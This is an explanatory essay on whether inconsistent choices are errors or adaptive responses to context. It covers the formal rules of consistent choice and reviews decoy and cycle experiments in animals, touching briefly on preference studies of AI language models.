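# Are inconsistent choices by AI models defects or sensible responses to context?

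## What makes a set of choices inconsistent?

Researchers who study decision making call a set of choices consistent when one fixed ranking of the options could have produced all of them. People, other animals and AI language models (programs trained to predict and write text) all make inconsistent choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked models which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Some gray jays, which are forest birds, took one raisin near the mouth of a tube over two raisins deeper in, and two over three deeper still, but three over one.

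Economists and engineers have mostly treated inconsistent choices as errors. Biologists have been slower to do so. Some have worked out conditions under which a well-adapted animal would choose inconsistently, while other odd choices look like side effects of how nervous systems are built. One question is whether either explanation applies to AI models, whose habits of choice come from training rather than natural selection. Another is what someone trying to learn a chooser's values from its choices should do when those choices are inconsistent.

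"Inconsistent" covers several different failures, though, and evidence of one is often no evidence of another.

### The rules

The rules make sense only once "preference" is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, which places them in a mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choice alone. The choice-based sense is the usable one for jays and language models. In this sense, a preference is a pattern of choosing one option over another, described as if it came from a ranking. A bird that takes option a over option b on 40 visits out of 50 prefers a to b, regardless of what it feels. Chawla and colleagues describe their models' preferences in the same "as if" sense and make no claim about mechanism.

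**Completeness** is the rule that for any two options, the chooser prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. A chooser with no attitude towards even one pair of options has incomplete preferences. Most experiments cannot detect this because they force a choice on every trial, which makes the data look complete even when the chooser's preferences are not. The psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober criticised this practice in *Transitivity of Preferences* in 2011. It is also a concern for AI models, which often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or say they are picking at random, according to Chawla and colleagues.

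**Transitivity** is the rule that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. No scoring of the options can reproduce a preference cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. Three pairs with two possible answers each allow eight patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair will therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so one cycle from a single pass through the pairs shows very little.

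Transitivity concerns pairs. Two further rules concern what happens when the menu grows. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** is the rule that the relative preference between two options does not change when a third joins them. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that the rule comes in versions of different strictness. A loose version asks only that a stay ahead of b. The strict version, the constant-ratio rule, asks that the odds stay the same:

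P(a from {a, b}) / P(b from {a, b}) = P(a from {a, b, c}) / P(b from {a, b, c})

**Regularity** is the rule that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Suppose a chooser picks option a 60% of the time when the only other option is b. Here are four things that could happen when option c is added.

| Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Ratio of a to b | Constant ratio | Regularity | a still ahead of b |
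|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 36% | 10% | 1.5, as before | holds | holds | yes |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.25 | fails | holds | yes |
| 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.88 | fails | holds | no |
| 65% | 30% | 5% | 2.17 | fails | fails | yes |

Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, note that any choices that violate regularity also violate the constant-ratio form of independence, but the reverse isn't true. If adding an option raises a's share, the other original options have less to divide between them, so at least one must lose share and its ratio to a must change.

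The pattern in the third row can arise even when every individual chooses consistently. Let a be trout, b steak and c salmon. Out of 100 diners, 60 want fish and 40 want steak, so trout leads when it is the only fish on the menu. When salmon is added, 25 of the trout eaters switch to it, which leaves trout at 35, behind steak at 40.

The last row is harder to excuse. Hardly anyone chooses c, yet adding it moves choosers from b to a. An option like c, which is rarely chosen but can shift choices between the others, is called a decoy. A decoy is usually clearly worse than a but not clearly worse than b. Rath and colleagues recount that regularity was for a time the only rule of rational choice that no experiment had found people violating, until Huber, Payne and Puto found violations using decoys of this kind.

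A context effect is any change in preference between the same two options caused by what surrounds them, such as a decoy. An order effect is a change in preference caused only by which option comes first. A language model shows an order effect if it picks option a 70% of the time when a is listed first and 45% of the time when a is listed second.

### When the same question gets different answers

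Transitivity in this form assumes a chooser who always gives the same answer. Animals and people don't, and neither do language models, though for a slightly different reason. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software then usually draws one at random. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read those probabilities directly instead of drawing answers, but if a model assigns 60% to option a and 40% to option b, it is still unclear whether it prefers a. They argue that variation alone is not irrational. Researchers need a standard for how lopsided the split must be to count as a preference.

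P(a, b) is the share of trials on which the chooser takes a over b. **Weak stochastic transitivity** says that if P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least one half, then P(a, c) is also at least one half. **Strong stochastic transitivity** says that, under the same condition, P(a, c) is at least as large as the larger of the other two. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) give a case where the first two rates are 0.6 and 0.8. The weak rule then requires P(a, c) to be at least 0.5, and the strong rule requires at least 0.8. They favour an intermediate condition, moderate transitivity, under which P(a, c) must exceed 0.6.

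The strong rule is too strict to serve as a test of good sense. He and Natenzon retell an old example of a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, and the child picks it over the first every time. The strong rule now implies that the child must also pick the belled bicycle over the pony every time, but the child naturally still hesitates between those two.

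Choices can also violate strong transitivity when there is a right answer. Tversky and Russo showed prison inmates pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. Two rectangles of equal area but different shape split the choices evenly. A third, slightly larger than both, was chosen 85% of the time over the one it resembled but only 67% of the time over the other. Given the even split between the first two, strong transitivity requires at least 85% in both comparisons. The inmates' ranking of areas was sound, but some pairs were harder to compare. A breach of strong transitivity therefore reflects how choosers compare options and need not mean that they lack a ranking.

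### One ranking plus noise

Two families of statistical model compete to explain variable choices. A single-ranking model gives each option one score and treats every inconsistency as independent noise. Bradley–Terry is the best known. If s(a) and s(b) are the scores, then

P(a, b) = exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b)))

An option's strength is exp(s). If a, b and c have strengths 9, 3 and 1, then a beats b with probability 9/12 (75%), b beats c with probability 3/4 (also 75%), and a beats c with probability 9/10 (90%). The odds multiply along the chain, so odds of 3 to 1 for a over b and 3 to 1 for b over c give odds of 9 to 1 for a over c. The Thurstone model works much the same way, with bell-curve noise.

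This chooser will still cycle occasionally, even though it has a consistent ranking. The chance of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a in a single pass is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or about 5.6%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so roughly one pass in nine produces a cycle. These cycles disappear when the choices are averaged over many trials. The underlying choice rates can never cycle, and they always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because the gap in score between a and c is at least as large as the gap between a and b or between b and c.

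AI developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to turn human comparisons of answers into a score, which they then train an AI model to increase. Evaluators also use it to rank AI models. If Bradley–Terry's assumption about noise is wrong, the resulting scores average over something other than noise.

### Several rankings

The other family assumes that the chooser has more than one ranking. In a mixture of rankings, each choice follows one ranking drawn at random from several, each of which is consistent in itself. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student who meets an adviser three times a week and each time offers a choice of two meeting places. The adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Over the months, the student comes to suspect that the adviser is irrational, because the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library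 two times in three, the library over the coffee shop just as often, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often.

With a for the alumni centre, b for the library and c for the coffee shop, the three days give three equally common rankings:

- Monday: a, b, c
- Wednesday: b, c, a
- Friday: c, a, b

Suppose someone ranks three options in the order a, b, c on Monday, b, c, a on Wednesday, and c, a, b on Friday. Across the three days, they prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a two-thirds of the time. This is the voting paradox Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with one person's rankings on different days replacing those of different voters. The combined choices violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although each choice is consistent with that day's ranking.

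A mixture cannot explain everything, however. Take the three statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". A strict ranking (one without ties) can make at most two of them true, since all three together would be a cycle. Now draw rankings at random in whatever proportions you like. The average number of true statements per draw is P(a, b) + P(b, c) + P(c, a), and an average of numbers that never exceed 2 cannot exceed 2 either. So

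P(a, b) + P(b, c) + P(c, a) ≤ 2

The adviser's cycle, at two thirds per link, adds up to 2, which is exactly the limit. A cycle at 70% per link adds up to 2.1, and no mixture of strict rankings can produce it. Since P(c, a) is 1 − P(a, c), the same limit is often written as P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1 and called the triangle inequality. With up to five options, checking every triple in both directions is enough to tell whether some mixture fits, but larger sets need further conditions.

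Choices can exceed the limit even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, the student's friend has an adviser who chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity, but the adviser chooses c over a 30% of the time, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. Someone drawing from a mixture of rankings who matched the first two rates would choose a over c at least 80% of the time. Wasson and colleagues show that rates of 1, 1 and ½ for the pairs ab, bc and ac also satisfy weak transitivity but fail the mixture test, while rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 fail weak transitivity but pass the mixture test. Checking only for cycles in majority preferences therefore doesn't test whether the choices fit a mixture of rankings.

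With 20 trials per pair, the sum for a 70% cycle has a standard error of about 0.18, so an observed 2.1 is consistent with a true value of 2. With 1,000 trials per pair, the standard error falls to about 0.025, and 2.1 becomes hard to attribute to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for this sampling error when they tested 18 people on three sets of five gambles each. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 23 satisfied every inequality and only two broke them by more than chance would allow, both from the same person. The 
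low number of violations was not due to a weak test, because none of 1,000 simulated choosers whose true rates lay outside the limits produced data that fell inside them. Four of twelve gray jays, however, did break the limit significantly.

The limit of 2 has a counterpart for larger menus. A ranking that puts a at the top of {a, b, c} also puts it at the top of {a, b}, so adding c can't increase the number of rankings that put a first. Every mixture of rankings therefore obeys regularity. The trout and steak example is such a mixture, but no mixture can produce the decoy effect in the last row of the table, however many rankings it includes.

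The two families overlap, which causes some confusion in the literature. Adding independent noise to one set of scores puts the options in some order on each draw, so a single-ranking model is itself a special kind of mixture. It obeys the limit of 2 as well as the stricter rule of strong transitivity. Writers use "random utility model" for both families. Chawla and colleagues use it to mean fixed scores with independent noise, so they can say that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The "general random utility model" of Wasson and colleagues is any mixture of rankings, and He and Natenzon also use the term in that wide sense. In the wide sense, Chawla and colleagues' statement is false, as the adviser example shows. To interpret a claim that some model's choices "reject random utility", a reader needs to know which of the two meanings was tested.

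### Four readings of an inconsistency

When a chooser's answers break one of these rules, the most mundane explanation is noise, meaning that the chooser has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. If that is right, the cycle should disappear with more trials. This is the only explanation under which averaging the answers loses nothing of interest.

Another possibility is that the situation changed without the observer noticing. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. The diner was no longer hungry after dinner, so nobody would call that a cycle. They also describe a guest who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, because taking the last apple would be rude, but takes an apple when there are as many apples as mangoes. A hidden change can even push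 the sum above the limit of 2, because the proof assumes the same mix of rankings for all three pairs. If the student had offered a or b only on Mondays, b or c only on Wednesdays, and c or a only on Fridays, the adviser would have cycled every time, for a sum of 3.

The inconsistency may instead be adaptive. A choice rule is adaptive if, on average, it increases whatever selection or training rewarded in the environment where the rule formed. Such a rule can let the other available options affect a choice because, in that environment, they carried information or changed what was worth doing next. An adaptive rule can still leave the chooser worse off in a particular experiment, because the average is taken over the environment where the rule formed.

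An inconsistency may instead be a by-product, a feature that nothing favoured but that follows from how the chooser is built. Some by-products are harmless and others are faults. For example, a language model might tend to choose whichever answer is listed first. If first-listed answers were right more often in the text and feedback it learned from, the tendency is adaptive in the sense above, even if it annoys users. If they were not, and the tendency comes from how the network handles position, it is a by-product. The model's choices could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the training environment: the text the model learned to predict, the human or AI feedback it received, and the tasks that earned it rewards.

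## What inconsistent choices do animals make?

The usual example of an animal choosing in a circle comes from *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (Waite, 2001). Waite offered gray jays, which collect and store food, two of three options at a time: one raisin 28 cm into a tube (a), two raisins 42 cm in (b), or three raisins 56 cm in (c). Every jay preferred a to b and b to c, but none preferred a to c.

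The finding that "no jay preferred a to c" leaves two possibilities for each bird. It may have preferred c to a, which makes a cycle, or taken the two about equally often, which doesn't. Both patterns break transitivity, but a bird that splits its choices evenly between a and c could be drawing on several rankings. That is possible only if the rates at which it takes a over b, b over c, and c over a add up to no more than 2. With the third rate at 50%, the sum is 1.8 if the first two are 65% each, but 2.1 if they are 80% each, which is over the limit.

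In the reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues, four of the 12 jays made choices lopsided enough to break the limit, and these results are hard to dismiss as accidents. If all 12 birds had been drawing on mixtures of rankings, a test at the 5% level might have flagged one, but the chance of it flagging four or more would be about 1 in 450. At least some of the four were probably doing something that no fixed mixture of rankings can explain. Such a mixture may explain the other eight birds' choices.

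### Few reported cycles have had a proper test

The jays stand out because Regenwetter and colleagues found little other evidence of cycles that holds up under the same scrutiny. They reviewed more than 20 studies of cycles in people and animals and repeatedly found the same faults. Many researchers had simply counted cycles. Others had looked for one particular cycle and ignored the rest, or had tested each pair of options separately when the rule concerns all the pairs together. Waite made both of these mistakes, and so did Sharoni Shafir, who in 1994 reported cycles in some honeybees choosing between artificial flowers. The jay data held up under a better test, but the reanalysis did not include the honeybees, so it is still unclear whether their choices were cyclic.

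Counting breaches can mislead because many small ones can be weaker evidence than one large one. A 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which used choices among five gambles, became the standard demonstration of cycles in people. One participant broke six of the 20 limits that apply to five options, but all six breaches were slight, and chance alone would produce a misfit at least that large about a third of the time (P = 0.34). Another participant broke only one limit, but chance would produce a misfit at least that large less often (P = 0.20), though the result was still not significant.

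Tversky had also picked his eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, but only one of the eight broke the limits significantly. Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that just one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted at least 110 later studies that still cited Tversky as proof that people choose irrationally.

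None of this shows that animals or people always have transitive preferences. With 20 trials per pair, the test missed about a quarter of the simulated choosers who lay outside the limits. But readers can learn very little from a report of "intransitive" animals published before about 2010 unless someone has reanalyzed the individual data.

### What animals do when a decoy appears

Most of the other animal experiments add a third option to a choice between two. The third option is usually a decoy, which is clearly worse than one of the original options (the target) but not the other (the competitor). People often shift towards the target when a decoy is added.

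In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) expected hummingbirds to do the same. They trained 16 wild male rufous hummingbirds to drink from wells in a plastic plate, each ringed with a colour that marked its contents. The target held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution, the competitor 45 microlitres at 30%, and the decoy 10 microlitres at 35%. The decoy was smaller and less sweet than the target, but sweeter than the competitor. Each bird chose between two types of well in one treatment and among all three in the other, and the researchers analysed its last 100 choices in each.

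Adding the decoy shifted the birds' preference away from the target and towards the competitor, the opposite of the expected effect. Without the decoy, they took the competitor 59% of the time and the target 41%. With it, they took the competitor 54% of the time, the target 28% and the decoy 17%. The odds in favour of the competitor over the target rose from about 1.5 to 1.9, which breaks the constant-ratio rule (P = 0.039).

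Regularity held for the group as a whole, since neither of the original options gained share. Bateson and colleagues report that seven individual birds violated it, but the increases were between one and nine choices in a hundred. The largest increase, from 45 to 54, could easily occur by chance in samples of that size.

The remaining effect closely resembles the trout and steak example. Bateson and colleagues suspect that the birds attended mainly to volume, which varied far more between the wells than sweetness did. The decoy's volume (10) is close to the target's (15) and far from the competitor's (45), so the decoy would take most of its choices from the target, which a mixture of rankings can produce. An earlier experiment by Hurly and Oseen, on flowers whose nectar was more or less variable, may be a stronger case of inconsistency. All four birds tested with both two and three types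 of flower chose the moderately variable type more often when there were three. This violates regularity, but four birds is a small sample.

A decoy shifted fruit bats' preferences in the same direction as it shifts people's. Hemingway, Aversa and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent preferences in wild fruit bats*, offered 18 wild-caught bats ripe banana and papaya, with or without unripe banana as a decoy. Adding the unripe banana raised the bats' relative preference for ripe banana over papaya by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 35). Eleven bats shifted toward ripe banana and four toward papaya. The measure excludes choices of the decoy, so it tests the constant-ratio rule, not regularity. Most bats also made fewer than 20 choices per treatment. Shafir, Waite and Smith, in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*,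 also found that adding an option changed the animals' relative preference between the original two.

In people, decoys work best when the chooser is close to indifferent between the main options. So in *Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)*, Marini, Boschetti and colleagues (2022) first found roughly how much of a less-liked food it took to outweigh two pieces of a favourite for each of 14 capuchins. When they then added a decoy, a single piece of the favourite, beside the two pieces, the monkeys chose the two pieces more often than they had without it. This increase disappeared when the researchers cut the time for choosing to 90% of each monkey's average. Marini and colleagues infer from this that the effect depends on comparing the options, which takes time.

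Individual monkeys responded differently to the decoy and to time pressure. In the trials where the monkeys had originally chosen the less-liked food most of the time, nine monkeys chose the favourite more often once the decoy appeared without time pressure, and five chose it less often. Totò went from choosing the favourite 10% of the time to 68%, while Rucola went from 45% to 8%. Robinia chose the favourite 70% of the time without time pressure and 24% with it, but Cognac and Robiola chose it more often under pressure.

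The trials without decoys also came first for every monkey, so some of these swings could reflect changes in taste over the four-month study. When the decoy was a half portion of the less-liked food, the six monkeys with usable data again shifted towards their favourite, and so away from the target, with or without time pressure. A general drift towards the favourite would produce this shift with either decoy. However, Marini and colleagues found no such shift when the added item was not a proper decoy, meaning that both main options beat it or neither did.

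Decoy studies in other primates have also had mixed results. Marini, Colaiuda and colleagues (2024), in *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making*, list six earlier studies, three of which found no decoy effect, including the largest, with 32 great apes. The Marini group attributes these failures to experiments that did not start with animals nearly indifferent between the options. That is plausible, but so far it is only an after-the-fact explanation.

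### A decoy the animal can't have

A phantom decoy is an option that the chooser can detect but can't take, and is usually better than the target. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) tested one on free-living swamp wallabies in an Australian national park. At 45 plots they put out two foods that the wallabies liked about equally: a target with more nitrogen, which plant-eaters often lack, and a competitor with more sugar. In the phantom treatment they added a food with 2.8 times the target's nitrogen. The wallabies could eat it for two days, and on the third day the researchers covered it with mesh so that the animals could smell it but not reach it.

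How often wallabies chose the target over the competitor did not differ significantly across treatments (P = 0.284). Jarvis and colleagues then compared choices at the same plot with and without the phantom. A switch was more likely at plots where a wallaby had chosen the target without the phantom than at plots where it had chosen the competitor (P = 0.044). They conclude that the phantom pushed wallabies away from the target, and that this did not show in the group figures because individuals switched in both directions.

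That comparison can't support the conclusion by itself, because such a gap could appear even if the phantom had no effect. If each wallaby picked the competitor 65% of the time with or without a phantom, 65% of those that picked the target on one occasion would pick the competitor on the next and so count as switching. Only 35% of those that first picked the competitor would switch.

More strangely, when all three foods were available, the wallabies went first for the richest one on only 8 of 32 visits, although they had preferred it to each of the others in pairs and did so again afterwards. If a chooser's ranking of the foods varies from visit to visit, but it takes one food over each of two rivals 75% of the time, it should still take that food first at least half the time when all three are on offer. The wallabies' pairwise rates are uncertain (the first trials are compatible with rates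 from 50% to 89%), and the researchers tracked plots, not individual animals. Still, this result looks more worth repeating than the phantom effect. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three foods in a busy forest were too much for the wallabies to process.

### Animals that choose consistently

In other experiments, animals have chosen very consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave male fruit flies a choice between females from two inbred lines, testing all 45 pairings of ten lines. If the males had mated at random, about 30 of the 120 possible sets of three lines would have formed cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Only about six did. A repeat of the experiment also found about six cycles, and males from an unrelated strain produced about one. Blind males, and sighted males in the dark, produced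 no cycles.

The fly results deserve as much scepticism as the jay results. Each male chose only once, so the ranking describes the population, and a majority's choices can be transitive even when some individuals' choices are not. Arbuthnott and colleagues reply that two unrelated strains would be unlikely to agree so well unless individual males shared the ranking. The females also influenced the results, since receptive females mated sooner. After a statistical correction for receptivity, 88% of the sets were still free of cycles, compared with 75% expected by chance. Males tended to mate with the lines that produced more offspring, which would make their choices adaptive, but the correlation was significant only when the researchers left out one fertile, unpopular line.

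Ant colonies resist decoys, at least when they choose nests. In an experiment described by Scientific American in *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies split about evenly between two kinds of nest, and adding inferior decoy nests made no difference. *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* reports that isolated ants switched their preference between two nests after encountering an unattractive decoy, while intact colonies did not. A likely reason, described in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, is that a colony's choice emerges as ants recruit one another, and many of those ants may know only one of the nests and so have nothing to compare it with.

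### Decoys in judgements of size

Some researchers have looked for decoy effects in simple perception, where the options have no value to weigh up. Parrish, Evans and Beran (2015), in *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) exhibit the decoy effect in a perceptual discrimination task*, had seven monkeys pick the larger of two rectangles. The monkeys did better when a smaller third rectangle matched the orientation of the correct answer and worse when it matched the wrong one. Ibarra and Suri (2025), in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, preregistered their prediction, gave the same task to 50 people for 400 trials each, and found no reliable decoy effect. The macaque result might still be right, since they tested people, but their finding weakens the case that decoys affect perception in general.

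Rath and colleagues think that many of these failures didn't involve a true decoy. If the target and the competitor are rectangles with an area of 50 and the decoy has an area of 40, someone who judges by area will see that the decoy is worse than both, so it gives the target no special advantage. People did shift towards the target when Rath and colleagues used star shapes that made the decoy's inferiority to the target much easier to see than its inferiority to the competitor, but not when they used rectangles arranged in a triangle. This explains much of the confusion, but it also means the effect occurs in fewer situations than its reputation suggests. Rath and colleagues also mention a careful experiment with films that found an effect of zero, even though it met every condition then thought necessary.

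### Which anomalies are well established?

Small samples make all of these results harder to trust. Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, in *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, combined 28 meta-analyses of animal learning, memory and decision-making. They estimate that the average study had a 17% chance of detecting the typical effect in its area, or 9% after correcting for the fact that positive results are published more often. When the chance is that low, a study usually reaches significance because luck has inflated the effect. Significant results therefore overstated the true effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average, or 7.8 after the correction, and about one in ten would point in the wrong direction.

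Those averages cover far more than decoys and cycles. But the jay, hummingbird, bat, capuchin and macaque experiments used 7 to 18 animals each, and the hummingbird and wallaby effects only just reached significance. The risk of getting an effect's direction wrong matters especially for decoys, because much of the disagreement is about which way they shift animals' choices.

Adding an option can change how an animal divides its choices between the options it already had. This is the mildest anomaly and the best established. Several research groups have found it in birds, bees, bats and monkeys, although nobody can yet reliably predict the direction of the change, and ant colonies don't seem to show it. The evidence for violations of regularity is much weaker, coming from a handful of hummingbirds and from monkeys whose preferences may have changed over time. The effect of phantom decoys in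 the wild is unproven.

The evidence that animals choose in cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) comes mainly from four gray jays. Their choices are hard to explain by noise or a fixed mixture of rankings, but a change in the birds' state between pairings could still explain them. Schuck-Paim and colleagues, who studied energy state in starlings, warn that animals have to learn about options by experiencing them, and that this often changes the animals' state.

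## How can an animal that maximises its gains choose in a circle?

An experimenter who feeds an animal also changes how hungry it is, and a hungry animal may be right to choose differently from a full one. Schuck-Paim and colleagues designed their starling experiment to test whether differences in hunger alone could produce a decoy effect. Biologists have also described a subtler cause of inconsistency, in which the animal is equally hungry throughout but the options in front of it affect what it can expect later.

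### Decoys that changed how much the birds ate

The starlings pecked coloured keys for crushed food pellets. The two main options were a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one. The birds also encountered two decoys, each in a separate treatment.

| Option | Food units | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, counting the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
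| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Generous decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Meagre decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Food per second of delay predicts starlings' preferences well. By that measure, the two main options were equal and both decoys were half as good. But a 60-second pause followed every meal. With the pause included, the generous decoy supplied four times as much food per minute as the meagre one, and more than the quick option, which was supposed to be better. A bird that trained with the generous decoy therefore ended up better fed.

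Schuck-Paim and colleagues first tested the effect of feeding alone, without offering any decoys. Ten birds chose between the large and quick options while receiving free food at intervals. Each bird received amounts that mimicked the generous decoy in one treatment and the meagre decoy in the other. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when the free food was meagre (F = 12.1, P < 0.008).

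Twelve other birds, in two groups of six, then trained with the real decoys. One group received no extra food to make up for the difference in intake between the two treatments. When these birds chose between the two main options alone, they again chose the large one more often in the meagre treatment, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (F = 7.4, P = 0.06). The other group received extra food that equalised their intake across the treatments, and their preferences did not differ detectably (F = 0.2, P = 0.677).

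Within a single treatment, where hunger was the same and only the number of lit keys differed, neither group of birds detectably broke regularity or changed its ratio between the two main options (all P > 0.1). Comparing choices across treatments could make the uncorrected birds look irrational. They chose the quick option for a larger share of their three-way choices in the generous treatment than of their two-way choices in the meagre one, which looks like a breach of regularity (P = 0.049), and their ratio between the two main options also changed (P = 0.039). But they were also better fed when they made the three-way choices.

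With only six birds per group, failing to find an effect in the corrected group is weak evidence that there was none. The analyses also compared each bird with itself and did not test whether the two groups differed. The free-feeding result is firmer, as is the finding that the uncorrected birds' preference for the large option grew faster over a session in the meagre treatment than in the generous one (P = 0.006), as expected if a food shortage was building up. The corrected birds showed no such difference (P = 0.32).

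### Why hunger should matter

Of the two main food options, the large one always brought in more food per minute, but birds preferred it more strongly when they were hungry. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that this is because each extra unit of food matters less to an animal that already has plenty, and animals make a mistake less often when it does them more harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of a bird's reserves equals the square root of their size. A bird with 4 units in reserve reaches 9 by taking the large option and 6 by taking the quick one. The benefits are 3 and 2.45, so the bird loses 0.55 if it wrongly takes the quick option. A bird with 20 units reaches 25 or 22, for benefits of 5 and 4.69. It loses only 0.31 by the same mistake, so the hungrier bird has more reason to choose correctly.

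A simpler possibility is that well-fed birds were paying less attention. They took longer to start pecking in the generous treatment. A study of monkeys, *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, fits either account. One monkey, Ada, produced several cycles among foods after eating her fill. But she faced each pair only twice, so her cycles could easily have been careless errors.

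Differences in feeding might explain some of the earlier decoy results too. In the hummingbird experiment, the decoy gave less energy per second than either of the other wells, so birds that sometimes drank from it would have been hungrier. Hungrier birds should favour the well with the highest rate of gain, which was the competitor, and the birds' preferences did shift towards it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues make a similar point about another gray jay experiment, in which one group had collected about 62 raisins before the test and the other about 25.

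Hunger is a less convincing explanation for the hummingbirds' choices. The decoy would have cut their intake by only about 5%, judging by the rates of gain and the birds' average choices. In the starling experiment, the free food gave birds roughly a quarter more per minute in one treatment than in the other. Schuck-Paim and colleagues say the hummingbird explanation is a possibility that needs checking, and they don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency.

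Equal hunger at the moment of choice may not rule out such effects, because hunger during learning can influence later choices. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues) reviews experiments in which birds, insects and fish preferred a food source they had learned about while hungry, even when the alternative was just as profitable or more so. In the simulations it describes, this bias evolves where conditions drift slowly between rich and poor and animals can't observe them directly. Low reserves are then evidence that conditions are poor, which is when choosing correctly matters most.

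### A dangerous option as insurance

The available options can also be evidence about the future, because food that is there today is often still there tomorrow. *Natural selection and context-dependent values* (Houston, 1997) connected selection with values that vary by context. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that an animal maximising its fitness could break transitivity because an option it doesn't choose may protect it against a run of bad luck.

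An invented example, much simpler than the published models, shows how this can produce a full cycle. A bird must survive two days, and it can go one day without food but not two. On the first day it must choose one of the available places to search for food. If it eats, it can spend the second day in shelter. If it doesn't, it must choose again from the same places on the second day.

- The hedge has no predators, but the bird finds food there only 30% of the time.
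- In the meadow, predators kill the bird 10% of the time. If it survives, it finds food half the time.
- In the cornfield, predators kill the bird 15% of the time. If it survives, it always finds food.

Suppose the bird can choose between the hedge and the meadow. After a day without food, its best option is the meadow, where its chance of surviving and eating is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If it starts at the hedge, its chance of surviving both days is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45, or 61.5%. If it starts in the meadow, the chance is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45), or about 65.3%, so it should start there.

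When the cornfield is available, a hungry bird can go there on the second day and survive 85% of the time. This makes a first day without food much less dangerous, so starting somewhere poor but safe becomes more attractive.

| Places on offer | Survival after a foodless first day | Starting at the hedge | Starting in the meadow | Starting in the cornfield | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
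| Hedge and meadow | 45% | 61.5% | 65.3% | – | Meadow |
| Hedge and cornfield | 85% | 89.5% | – | 85% | Hedge |
| Meadow and cornfield | 85% | – | 83.3% | 85% | Cornfield |
| All three | 85% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 85% | Hedge |

Each pair comes with its own prospects for the second day, so the bird should choose the meadow over the hedge, the hedge over the cornfield, and the cornfield over the meadow. If it always makes the best choice, the rates of these three choices add up to 3, above the limit of 2 for a fixed mixture of rankings.

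The example also breaks regularity. When the bird can choose only between the hedge and the meadow, it never starts at the hedge. When the cornfield is also available, it always starts at the hedge. Pete Trimmer, a biologist who works with Houston and McNamara, published a model in 2013 in which optimal behaviour violates regularity. Fawcett and colleagues explain such violations with the same insurance argument.

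This argument holds only if the best choice depends on the animal's reserves, so that a dangerous but rich option is worth using in an emergency but not when the animal is well fed. Options must also persist from one day to the next. If the bird could count on the cornfield on the second day regardless of what was on offer on the first, it would always rank the hedge first, the cornfield second and the meadow third.

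The bird is equally hungry at the first choice in every pair. An experimenter who equalised feeding, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues did, would still find the cycle, because the pairs differ in how easily the bird could recover from hunger later.

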